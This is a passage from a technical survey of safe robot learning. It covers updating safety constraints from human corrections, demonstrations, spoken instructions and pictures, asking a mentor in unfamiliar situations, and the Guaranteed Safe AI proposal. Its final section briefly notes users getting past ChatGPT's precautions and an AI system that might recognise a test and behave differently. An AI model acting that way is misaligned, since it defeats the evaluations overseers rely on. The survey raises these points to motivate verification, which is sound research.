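People often find it easier to push a robot away from danger than to state a distance. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use only the direction of such a push and ignore its strength. Their robots use model predictive control: at each step, the robot plans a short series of actions, carries out the first one and plans again. Each plan has to satisfy a safety constraint of the form

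g = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + … + θᵣφᵣ ≤ 0.

The engineer chooses the features φ, which are functions of the plan such as the robot's position at a certain time. The r weights θ are unknown, and the engineer gives only a range for each. The planner minimises

B = J − γ ln(−g),

where J is the cost of doing the task badly. The second term grows without limit as g approaches zero, which keeps the plan inside the constraint.

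Xie and colleagues assume that a person's corrections, on average, point in a direction that lowers B for the weights the person has in mind, and that the person intervenes while the plan is still safe under those weights. Each assumption gives a linear inequality in θ, so a correction rules out some of the possible weights.

The robot's plan is already the best one for its current guess, so no direction improves it, and the first inequality holds with equality at that guess. The cut therefore always passes through the guess, and a guess near the centre of the remaining space guarantees a large cut. The robot uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the space, so each correction removes at least a fraction 1/r of the volume.

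This gives a limit on the number of corrections. If the acceptable weights include a ball of radius ρ, the robot reaches acceptable weights within

K = ln(volume of the ball / initial volume) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up. In a simulated pendulum task with two unknown weights, the initial area was 64 and ρ was 0.02, so the ball had an area of about 0.00126. Each correction at least halves the area, which gives a limit of 16. (Xie and colleagues print 17.28, which does not match their formula.) In 50 runs with computer-generated corrections, the robot needed about 12 on average. A comparison method that also used the strength of each correction needed about 240.

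The limit bounds how long the robot takes to learn acceptable weights, but doesn't guarantee that it will behave acceptably until then. In the car example, with a range from 0 to 3 metres, the first guess is 1.5. If the passenger wants 2 metres, the next guesses are 2.25 and 1.875, so two of the first three are too close to the wall. The car could start with the pessimistic value of 3 instead, but a push towards the wall would then show only that m is less than 3, which rules out none of the range. When feedback gives only a direction, the robot may learn nothing from the most cautious guess, whereas it can learn from approval of a specific distance even if the car keeps well away from the wall.

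Xie and colleagues rely on an emergency stop for safety during learning. A person can halt the robot and restart it from a safe place. This suits a slow robot arm, but a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop.

#### When no weights in the range fit

Xie and colleagues prove that if the person's constraint lies outside the initial range the engineer allowed, the guesses approach the boundary of that range as the number of corrections grows without limit. In practice, the program checks whether the guess is very close to the boundary after K − 1 corrections, and if so it reports that the range is probably wrong. In the pendulum task, they set the upper limit for both weights to 0.8 although one true weight was 1, and the program stopped after the seventh correction.

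The theorem concerns an infinite series of corrections, so a finite test can give a false alarm when the true weights lie near the boundary. The test may also miss a variable that the formula leaves out. Suppose a passenger wants 1 metre of clearance from walls and 2 metres from children, but the formula has only one margin. Pushes towards walls and away from children could lead to a guess of about 1.5 metres, which is well inside the range, so the test would not detect the missing variable.

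#### Tests with people

Fifteen participants taught robots in two simulation games and one physical task. In the first game, a drone had to fly through a narrow gate to targets behind it. In the second, a robot arm had to reach through a slot. Participants corrected the robot with a keyboard and could reset the game if they thought it had become unsafe. In the physical task, a Franka robot arm carried a watering pot past a sink and had to pour at least 50 grams of water into it on the way. Participants corrected the arm by pushing it, and the nozzle stayed sealed until they were satisfied.

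| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Average corrections in successful trials | Maximum allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 | 25 |
| Arm and slot | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 | 25 |
| Pouring water | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 | 15 |

These are good results for so little feedback, but they measure only whether the robot learned the task. The pouring criterion was how much water reached the target, which does not show how much missed it.

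The drone also learned less than its success rate suggests. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept hitting the top edge, and participants corrected it there. It learned a boundary that matches the top edge but none for the bottom edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail on targets below the gate.

This method includes no proof of an invariant, before or after an update. The constraint applies to a short plan, and in the pendulum task only to the next state. The robot re-plans with the new weights, but without a proof that a plan satisfying the constraint will still exist a few steps later.

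### Demonstrations

The driver in a recording of safe driving has accepted every state in it. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, turn such recordings into a barrier function with a proof. They assume that the engineer has a model of the dynamics and can estimate the state from a camera image, with a known limit on the error of each. At each state, some action must satisfy the barrier condition even after the engineer subtracts an allowance for each error.

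The method constructs the function h as follows:

1. Draw a small ball around each recorded state. The union of these balls is the region the expert has covered.
2. Label a thin layer around this region as unsafe, and sample states from it.
3. Find the smoothest function h that is clearly positive at the recorded states, clearly negative at the sampled states in the layer, and satisfies the barrier condition with room to spare for the actions the expert took.

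A Lipschitz bound extends these conditions to the states in between. Suppose h can change by at most 1 per metre and is −0.2 or less at every sample in the layer. If every point in the layer is less than 0.2 metres from a sample, h is negative throughout the layer, so the safe set cannot extend beyond it. If h also has to be at least 0.2 at the recorded states, those states must be at least 0.4 metres from every sample in the layer. The method therefore drops that requirement for recorded states that are closer, which shrinks the guaranteed part of the safe set.

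If the recordings are dense enough and the error limits are right, the result is a proof of invariance. As a way of learning what people accept, the method has two weaknesses. First, it treats the layer as "unsafe" only because the expert did not go there, the same ambiguity that affects specification mining. Second, the balls must lie entirely within the acceptable region, and the recordings cannot confirm that they do. If a driver passes a wall at 1 metre and the true limit is 0.8 metres, a ball with a radius of 0.3 metres contains unacceptable states.

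New recordings extend the covered region, but the engineer must then recompute h and recheck the conditions. The new safe set may leave out parts of the old one. The engineer can keep those parts by joining the two sets, as in the previous section. Lindemann and colleagues tested the method with camera images in the driving simulator CARLA, but did not study how the safe set grows as recordings arrive.

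*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs recordings of an expert's states but not the expert's actions. A network learns to give positive values to the expert's states and negative values to the states the learning robot visits, and the robot learns to seek states with high values. The network's training objective also has the form of a barrier condition. In simulated navigation, this reduced collisions, and a small physical robot avoided obstacles in layouts absent from its training.

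The method labels all of the robot's own states as unsafe, which Vishwakarma and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. As the robot improves, it visits more of the same states as the expert, so more of these labels are wrong. Training also penalises violations of the barrier conditions only at sampled states, so each update gives a new estimate of the safe set without a proof that the set is invariant.

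### Labels for borderline cases

A person's time is limited, so it makes sense to ask about the cases that are hardest to classify. Liu and Liu (2021), in *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction*, use verification software to find them. Their network predicts what a worker next to a robot is about to do, such as reaching for a part or assembling one, from the worker's movements. For each recorded movement, the software finds the smallest change that would alter the network's prediction. The changed movement lies on the boundary between two predictions, and an expert decides which label is right.

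The expert's label for the changed movement is useful either way. If it matches the original label, the network's changed prediction was wrong, and training on this example makes the network less sensitive to small variations. If it differs, the example shows where the true boundary is.

To save effort, the program sends a movement to the expert only if it differs from the recorded one by more than a set amount. Otherwise, the program gives it the same label as the recorded one. Because these automatic labels can be wrong, the program regularly discards them and looks for new borderline cases only around examples with trusted labels.

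The accuracy figures, from the slides of Liu (2023), *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, show how much wrong labels can cost.

| Training method | Accuracy after 1,000 passes | Accuracy after 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.9% | 81.6% |
| Borderline examples with automatic labels | 82.0% | 58.5% |
| Borderline examples with expert checks | 85.5% | 92.0% |

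According to Liu, the drop to 58.5% was mainly caused by incorrect labels. A small change to a hand movement can alter its meaning, whereas a small change to a picture of a handwritten digit rarely turns it into another digit. Expert checks improved the result by about 10 percentage points after 5,000 passes. The gain was only about 6 points over the best result of ordinary training, which got worse when it continued for too long.

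The same procedure could help find the boundary of the acceptable states. If a network classified distances from a wall as acceptable or not, the software would find the distance at which the classification changes, and a passenger could judge that distance. The verification here only selects examples and does not prove that the trained classifier is right or that any set is invariant.

### Spoken instructions and example images

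#### Adding forbidden areas to a map

In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) let a person tell a mobile robot what to avoid, such as an area surrounded by caution tape. A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, draws a box around the area in the camera image. The program uses a depth sensor to convert the box into an area on the floor, which it adds to the forbidden region. It then recomputes the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, starting from the previous one to save time. The robot's state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading, so the program can do this while the robot is driving.

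Of the methods for spoken instructions described here, this one comes closest to producing a new proof after each update. If the box covers the right area and the computation has finished, the new set is control-invariant for all disturbances within the assumed limits, apart from numerical error. In two simulated homes, the robot avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas that the person had named. Three comparison methods, which lacked the spoken instruction, the safety filter or both, failed to avoid both. In a test with a physical robot and caution tape, the trip took 26 seconds instead of 18, and the filter was active 29% of the time.

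The vision-language model determines how restrictive the result is. For the command to avoid the "floormat and weights" in a home gym, the forbidden area was 0.83 times the size of the true one. For "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the true size and covered most of the room.

Santos and colleagues also varied when the person spoke. Updating the safe set took 3 seconds, during which the robot can travel 3 metres at its top speed of 1 m/s. The robot still avoided the mat when the command came 9 seconds into the run, but could not avoid it completely when the command came at 12 seconds. The filter then steers the robot out of the forbidden area as fast as possible.

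Every command in this system is a complaint. The forbidden region grows with each one, and the safe set shrinks or stays the same.

#### Showing a picture of the unwanted outcome

*AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), accepts a constraint as a picture instead of a sentence. A person might show a robot arm a photograph of sweets in the wrong part of a table, and the arm must then avoid sweeping them there. Before deployment, *AnySafe* trains a value function in a learned world model, using many images as possible constraints. At run time, the picture is another input to the value function, so the safety filter adapts without further training.

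The program also needs a threshold for how similar a situation must be to the picture to count as a failure. It sets this threshold using pairs of images labelled "similar" or "not similar", so that it will recognise a new similar pair with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee covers only the comparison. The value function must also predict whether the robot can still avoid a failure, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that its errors are small.

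*AnySafe* tested this on a simulated car that moves at constant speed. The learned backup controller kept the car safe in 92.4% of runs from 250 starting states where staying safe was still possible. A filter trained for one fixed constraint achieved 90.8%, so the flexibility did not measurably reduce safety. The reported error rates imply that *AnySafe* misclassified about 8% of unsafe states as safe. In under 2% of cases across 30 trials with the physical arm, the objects came closer to the forbidden place than the threshold allowed.

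A new picture can replace the old one, so a part of the table that was forbidden in one task may be the target in the next. The safe set can therefore both gain and lose states, and the same network estimates it again after each change. The method also works only for constraints that resemble its training images.

#### One filter for many instructions

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes an instruction such as "avoid the milk box" as an input. They tested it in simulation, in 50 scenes per task, with a controller that ignores the instruction. One version of the filter received the exact positions of all objects, and the other received camera images.

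| Task | Filter | Runs with a forbidden collision | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | none | 76% | 100% |
| Moving a block | exact positions | 46% | 60% |
| Moving a block | camera images | 46% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | none | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping a table | exact positions | 48% | 9% |
| Wiping a table | camera images | 72% | 6% |

The filter reduced collisions, but many still occurred. It also prevented most of the wiping. Even with exact positions, almost half the runs ended in a forbidden collision, so poor vision is only part of the problem.

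To measure over-restriction, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene and named only one as forbidden. The block-moving controller made contact in 26% of runs when it headed for the forbidden object and 74% when it headed for the permitted one, so the filter also blocked about a quarter of the contacts that the instruction allowed. With objects absent from training, the rates were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones.

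They also tested whether vision-language models could judge from an image if a robot had violated an instruction. The most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures and 95% of the harmless scenes. Another model recognised 86% of the failures but raised a false alarm in 64% of the harmless scenes. A specification based on labels with these error rates would permit many states that people consider failures, though newer models may do better.

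#### Preferences and facts

People sometimes give wrong information about the world along with their preferences. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a driver describes the ride they want, and a language model translates this into a formula for how far the car may stray from the middle of its lane. If the driver also says that the road is dry, the language model turns this into only a starting estimate of the friction, which is then corrected using measurements.

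Their guarantee is about probability. Let Ψ be the estimated probability that the car will stay in its lane for a fixed time ahead, and let the required level be 90%. Each action has to satisfy

expected next Ψ ≥ Ψ − a(Ψ − 0.9),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that also accounts for the length of a time step. If Ψ is 0.95 and a is 0.5, it may fall to 0.925 on average. This is the barrier condition again, with a probability in place of a distance. Wang and colleagues prove that if Ψ starts above 90%, its expected value never falls below 90%.

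The theorem applies to whatever safe set the language model writes, so nobody has to prove it again after an update. But Ψ must start above the required level for the new set. A driver who asks for a narrower limit while the car is near the edge of the lane may violate this condition. In the experiments, instructions changed between drives. The guarantee also concerns an average. Ψ depends on the current friction estimate, so Ψ can be much too high while that estimate is wrong.

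In simulated drives on ice, where the true friction coefficient was 0.3 to 0.4, the driver claimed the road was dry. Based on this claim, three language models set starting friction estimates of 0.82 to 0.90. Measurements lowered the estimates to about 0.35, and the car stayed safe in 94 to 100% of runs. When the driver repeated the claim before a second drive, two models used the earlier data to choose lower starting estimates, but the third still started at 0.84. All the second drives were safe.

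Separating preferences from facts in this way also makes sense for other kinds of feedback. A passenger is the authority on how much clearance feels comfortable, but not on how well the brakes work.

### Which updates come with a proof

| Method | Feedback | What the update changes | Is the invariant proved again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | directions | weights of a constraint | no invariant |
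| Lindemann and colleagues | recorded states and actions | barrier function | yes, if the engineer repeats the calculation and its checks |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | recorded states | learned barrier function | no, only estimated |
| Liu and Liu | labels | classifier | no invariant |
| Santos and colleagues | spoken forbidden areas | map and value function | computed again, relative to the detected area |
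| Agrawal and colleagues | picture | input to a trained network | no, only estimated |
| Tabbara and colleagues | spoken instruction | input to a trained network | no, only estimated |
| Wang and colleagues | spoken preferences | safe set and starting estimate | the theorem carries over, but the probability is an estimate |

### Wrong, contradictory and late feedback

#### Wrong feedback

A mistaken approval is more dangerous than a mistaken complaint, because it loosens the specification. If a passenger approves a distance of 1.5 metres from a wall because a reflection makes the wall look farther away, the update removes the true margin from the list of hypotheses, and no checker will detect the mistake.

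Xie and colleagues report that wrong corrections were the main cause of failure in their user studies. In one drone trial, a participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start and could not undo the error. Each correction permanently cuts away some of the possible weights, so later corrections can only narrow down those that remain. Xie and colleagues suggest relaxing the inequality so that each cut removes a little less, or using statistics to discard suspicious corrections, but leave both to future work.

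An engineer can also require several approvals before enlarging the set. If 1 approval in 20 is wrong and the errors are independent, two approvals are both wrong in 1 case in 400. But errors often have a common cause, and the same reflection could mislead both passengers. A minimum margin that no approval can lower is safer. Storing the feedback itself also helps, because the engineer can then withdraw a mistaken approval and recompute the set. A withdrawal shrinks the set just as a complaint does, so it should take effect when the car is stationary and well away from the wall.

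#### Contradictory feedback

Suppose a passenger approves 1.5 metres on Monday and complains about 2 metres on Tuesday. No margin is consistent with both responses, so no hypotheses remain. Every state then meets the definition of safe under "every remaining hypothesis", because no hypothesis is left to rule any state out. A program that didn't check for this case would permit the car to hit the wall. When no hypotheses remain, the program should return to the largest margin in the original range and report the contradiction.

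The contradiction may mean that the specification lacks a variable. Perhaps the car was stationary on Monday and moving on Tuesday, and the passenger wants more room at higher speeds. When two passengers disagree, the car can use the larger margin while both are on board, though the more anxious passenger then sets the margin for both. Xie and colleagues allow a person's preferences to vary, but their limit on corrections assumes that one set of weights fits them all.

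An instruction can also contradict the scene. Tabbara and colleagues told a robot to grasp a cube of a certain colour when the only object of that colour was a cylinder. With the filter, the robot grasped the blocks in the right order by colour in 64% of runs. Tabbara and colleagues do not settle whether the robot should have refused, which depends on what the person meant.

#### Late feedback

Feedback about a moving machine takes effect after a delay, because the person has to notice the problem and react, and the program then has to compute a new set. If the delay is 2 seconds, a car at 10 m/s travels 20 metres, twice its stopping distance. Xie and colleagues assume that people intervene while the robot is still within the intended safe region, but that assumption is least likely to hold for inexperienced users and fast machines.

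Santos and colleagues use a recovery action that limits the damage from a late complaint. If the starting set is pessimistic, a late approval only causes a delay, because the car stays in a set that was already safe.

### Combining approvals, proof and growth

None of the systems described here combines human judgements, a newly proved invariant and a verified set that only grows, on a realistic task. Lindemann and colleagues use human judgements and prove an invariant, but they compute the set once from a fixed collection of recordings. Santos and colleagues recompute the safe set after each instruction, but their set only shrinks. The exploration methods in the previous section enlarge a verified set, but they learn from measurements of the machine and its surroundings, not from human judgements.

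Reversing the method of Santos and colleagues may be the most direct way to build a combined system. The robot would start with permission to move only in a small area around its charging station, and a person would approve further areas one at a time. After each approval, the program would add the states from which the robot can stay within the approved areas. The computation is feasible with three state variables.

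The vision-language model would then need to err by drawing boxes too small instead of too large. If the box around a forbidden exercise station is four times too large, the robot only has to take a longer route, but if the box around an approved area is too large, the robot may drive into places that nobody has approved. The program would therefore have to draw each approved area smaller than it appears, or show it to the person on a map for confirmation before the robot enters.

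## Asking a person before acting in unfamiliar situations

A robot that reaches a place nobody has approved can stop and ask a person what to do. Answering it at every step would take the person about as much effort as steering it, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when such a rule can keep a learner safe. Their learner has no model of the dynamics and no written specification, but it can ask a *mentor*, who shows the action they would take. They define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can undo, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. Most learning algorithms try all kinds of behaviour and keep what works, which is acceptable only if the learner can recover from every mistake.

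### Multiplying the chances of survival

The learner faces T rounds. In each round it observes an input x, a list of numbers describing the situation, and then either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before.

The probability of getting through every round is the product of all the payoffs. If each payoff is 0.999, the learner has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The learner never observes the payoffs, because it sees only whether a crash happened, not how likely it was.

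*Regret* is the mentor's product minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Ordinary online learning requires only that the average loss per round approach zero, so a learner that crashed 1,000 times in a million rounds could meet that standard.

The mentor's answer for one situation must also be useful in similar ones, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If the learner is in situation x and copies the mentor's action from situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Like the Lipschitz bounds in earlier sections, this is a smoothness assumption, but it applies to the mentor's advice rather than the dynamics.

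### Why some learners can never stop asking

Even with local generalization, rarely asking for help can be fatal. Suppose the input is a random number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and L is 1. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is right there. The right action is always safe. The wrong action is safe at the edges of a section, but its risk rises steadily to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, the most that local generalization allows.

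An answer in one section gives no information about any other. A learner that asks 100 times in a million rounds therefore has to guess in at least 9,900 sections, and it guesses wrong in about 495,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the learner's chance of surviving all of them is about 4 in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The right number of sections depends on the learner. With only 100 sections, the learner could find the right action in every section by asking 100 questions. With a million, the wrong action would do so little harm that even a learner that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving. The proof uses a number between these extremes, and such a number exists for every learner whose share of questions shrinks to zero. In the worst case, the regret of any such learner approaches 1 as T grows, even if the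 learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

### When a learner can become independent

The mentor's policy in this construction consists of 10,000 unrelated answers. A policy such as "fly if the wind is below a certain speed" has only one unknown number. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the share of questions both approach zero if the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and if that class is learnable in the ordinary online sense, where no mistake is catastrophic. Either of two standard conditions is enough:

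- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner.
- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, and the inputs are random and not too concentrated in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers.

### A wind limit for a fleet of drones

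For a single input variable, Plaut and colleagues give a simple algorithm with explicit bounds. Suppose a fleet of drones will have 1,000 opportunities to fly, in winds between 0 and 10 m/s. The mentor lets them fly in winds up to 6.34 m/s and grounds them above that. Flying is safe up to this limit, and each further metre per second of wind adds at most one percentage point to the crash risk, so L is 0.01.

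The program divides the wind speeds into intervals 0.1 m/s wide and asks once in each interval it encounters.

1. The wind is 4.02 m/s. The program has no answer between 4.0 and 4.1, so it asks, and the mentor says "fly".
2. At 4.07 m/s, the program reuses that answer and the drone flies.
3. At 6.31 m/s, the program asks again, and the mentor says "fly".
4. At 6.38 m/s, the program reuses the answer from 6.31. The mentor would have kept the drone on the ground. The answer came from a situation 0.07 m/s away, so the added risk is at most 0.07 percentage points.
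5. Once the program has used this interval 100 times, it splits it in half. It has no answer between 6.35 and 6.40, so it asks the next time the wind is in that range, and the mentor says "stay". From then on, the program can be wrong only between 6.34 and 6.35.

Without the split, the program could repeat the same small mistake hundreds of times, and the risks would add up.

Let g be the number of starting intervals per metre per second, here 10, and K the number of ranges in which the mentor's answer stays the same, here two. An interval splits after T/g uses. Plaut and colleagues prove that the program asks at most (10 + 4)g times for a range of 10 m/s and that its regret is at most 2LKT/g².

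| Opportunities to fly | Starting width of intervals (m/s) | Questions, at most | Regret, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 140 (14%) | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 14,000 (1.4%) | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 140,000 (14%) | 0.0004 |
| 1 billion | 0.00001 | 1.4 million (0.14%) | 0.004 |

The regret covers the whole period, so 0.04 means that the fleet's chance of getting through a million decisions without a crash is at most four percentage points below the mentor's. For a given number of flights, asking the mentor more often makes the fleet safer. Over longer periods, both limits can fall together. The bounds hold for any sequence of wind speeds, but they assume exact measurements, and ordinary wind gauges can't distinguish speeds 0.00001 m/s apart.

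Wind limits have infinite Littlestone dimension. An opponent can always choose a speed between the highest known "fly" and the lowest known "stay", so the learner may keep making mistakes forever. These mistakes are tolerable because they happen ever closer to the true limit, where they do little harm.

When there are several input variables, the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. These weights limit the number of mistakes. In other rounds, the algorithm draws a policy according to the weights and finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action that policy proposes. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the algorithm acts alone. Otherwise it asks, which limits the harm from each mistake.

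### Irreversible actions and rewards

This measure counts only catastrophes, so a fleet that never took off would get a perfect score. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards. Each action now also affects which states come next, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the learner.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of acting in unfamiliar situations with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. A learner without help can only guess. Some earlier theory avoids the problem by judging the learner only on the states it reaches. By that standard, a learner in Hell is doing as well as possible, since nothing it does there makes a difference. Plaut and colleagues instead start the learner and a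 mentor, whom it can ask for help, from the same state and measure regret by comparing their total rewards. A learner that ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven therefore has nearly the largest possible regret.

Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next states. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a similar state, those probabilities must be close to what the mentor's own choice in the present state would give. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where sizes of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the two cases would have to count as dissimilar despite their close sizes. The learner does not need the value of L, but it must be able to measure how far the present state is from earlier ones.

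The learner still follows a default policy in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones. To show that this also earns high rewards, the proof treats any departure from the mentor's likely path as a catastrophe. After a departure, the learner can lose at most one unit of reward in each remaining round, or about T in total over T rounds. If the probability of departing approaches zero as T grows, the expected average loss per round also approaches zero.

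Over T rounds, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of state variables. With a million rounds, this expression is about 3% of T for one variable and 59% for a drone with twelve. For the drone, it would take 10⁵² rounds to fall to 1%. These figures leave out constant factors, but they show why Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that data recorded before deployment could greatly reduce the number of questions.

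Earlier theory on asking for help assumed a more restricted environment. According to Plaut and colleagues, work by Kosoy and by Maillard and others in 2019 also covered rewards and irreversible actions, but only for a finite number of states, so a learner with enough time could ask about every one. But Kosoy's learner can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one.

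### Compared with a proved invariant

| | Proved invariant | Asking a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | specification, model of the dynamics, checker | mentor, measure of similarity, class of policies that includes the mentor's |
| Standard of safety | the written specification | the mentor's own behaviour |
| Guarantee | no violation at any step | expected performance close to the mentor's over a long enough period |
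| In an unfamiliar situation | a backup controller takes over | the learner asks |

The mentor can apply standards that nobody has written down. A bus driver brakes gently when passengers are standing in the aisle, and a learner can copy this without a rule about passengers. But the theory assumes that the mentor's action depends only on the input. If the input leaves out the passengers, the driver's braking will seem inconsistent to the learner.

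A learner that does as well as its mentor has zero regret, but it is only as safe as that mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor for a task is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that task.

The guarantee is also hard to quantify for a particular machine. The learner can operate without knowing L, but an engineer has to estimate L to know how large the regret might be. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, no learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds could be safe, even with a class of finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

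In the model, the mentor always answers before the learner has to act. A car at speed cannot wait for an answer, but if it is in a verified safe set, it could brake to a halt while the mentor decides. It therefore makes sense for fast machines to combine the two approaches, with a proof that the machine can always stop and a mentor who decides how it should continue.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

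Experiments on human intervention go back at least to 2017, when Saunders and colleagues studied how to use a person's judgement without too many interruptions. More recent experiments show that it is hard for a learner to choose when to ask.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the network learned to run right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the network often ran past it. A second network, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor.

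Trinh and colleagues first let the player ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. A program that looked for unusual patterns in the network's internal representation of the scene did better. Asking at random moments worked about as well as that program and clearly better than asking when unsure, probably because random questions also came early in the level.

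To find out why, they trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the game's images and asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the player's internal representation and asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). The representation apparently contained no information about the coin. If a learner measured similarity with such a representation, it would treat a misplaced coin as familiar and would not ask.

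The problem extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The learner could hand control to an expert and take it back, and each step under the expert's control carried a penalty. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. In 10 of the 19 environments, simple measures of the network's confidence clearly beat a detector trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

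Most methods performed much worse than a program that had practised with the expert in the test environments, so better rules for asking exist. The experts were trained networks or hand-written programs, which, unlike people, do not get tired or answer late.

### When nobody is available to answer

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the learner either abstains, which always earns zero, or follows a previously learned policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to be beneficial in one typical situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation. When the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had followed the policy.

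A learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance from the typical situation is infinite. Caution is therefore necessary, but it can also make learning impossible. Suppose L is 1 and all 1,000 inputs are 1,000 units from the typical situation. The policy might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999. Trying it once risks losing 999, while never trying it may mean giving up a total of 1,000.

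Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of the typical situation, and only where its observations have not shown that acting is harmful. The trusted distance is larger when the learner has more rounds ahead. They prove that the average regret per round approaches zero if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, though their bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

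Doing nothing must also be safe. A parked car can stay where it is, but a drone in the air needs a controller that can hover or land, and showing that it can do so safely from its current state again requires a model and a proof.

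## Language model agents and general AI systems

A *language model agent* is a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, that can also act through tools such as a booking system or a command line. Like most software, it can stop more easily than a drone can. Stopping halfway through changing a reservation does not cause a physical accident, as stopping a drone in flight might. But most other parts of a safety proof are harder to supply for such an agent than for a car.

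The car's state was two numbers, but an agent's state includes the conversation so far and the contents of the computers it can reach. For a system with wide influence, it also includes much of society. The induction argument works for any kind of state, but someone has to write down the set of safe states and predict how each step changes the state. Engineers can predict how a booking database responds to a cancellation because it follows a program, but they have no equation for a customer's next message or the public's reaction to a new technology.

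### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes such guarantees for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. It sets a condition for each of its three components:

- The world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the range of effects where it can't be exact.
- The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
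- The verifier should produce a quantitative guarantee that others can audit.

The strongest form of the guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, relative to the world model. A weaker form is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing time increases, so it may still be wrong when the calculation stops.

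The case for this approach starts from the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways past its precautions within a day. Long periods without failure are also limited evidence of safety. An automated car that fails on average once every million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Such a record is therefore weaker evidence than *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests when it concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The conclusion also fails if conditions change, for example because other drivers become more aggressive around automated cars, or if an AI system can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

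The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory over trial and error, but bridge engineers can measure the loads and materials in their equations.

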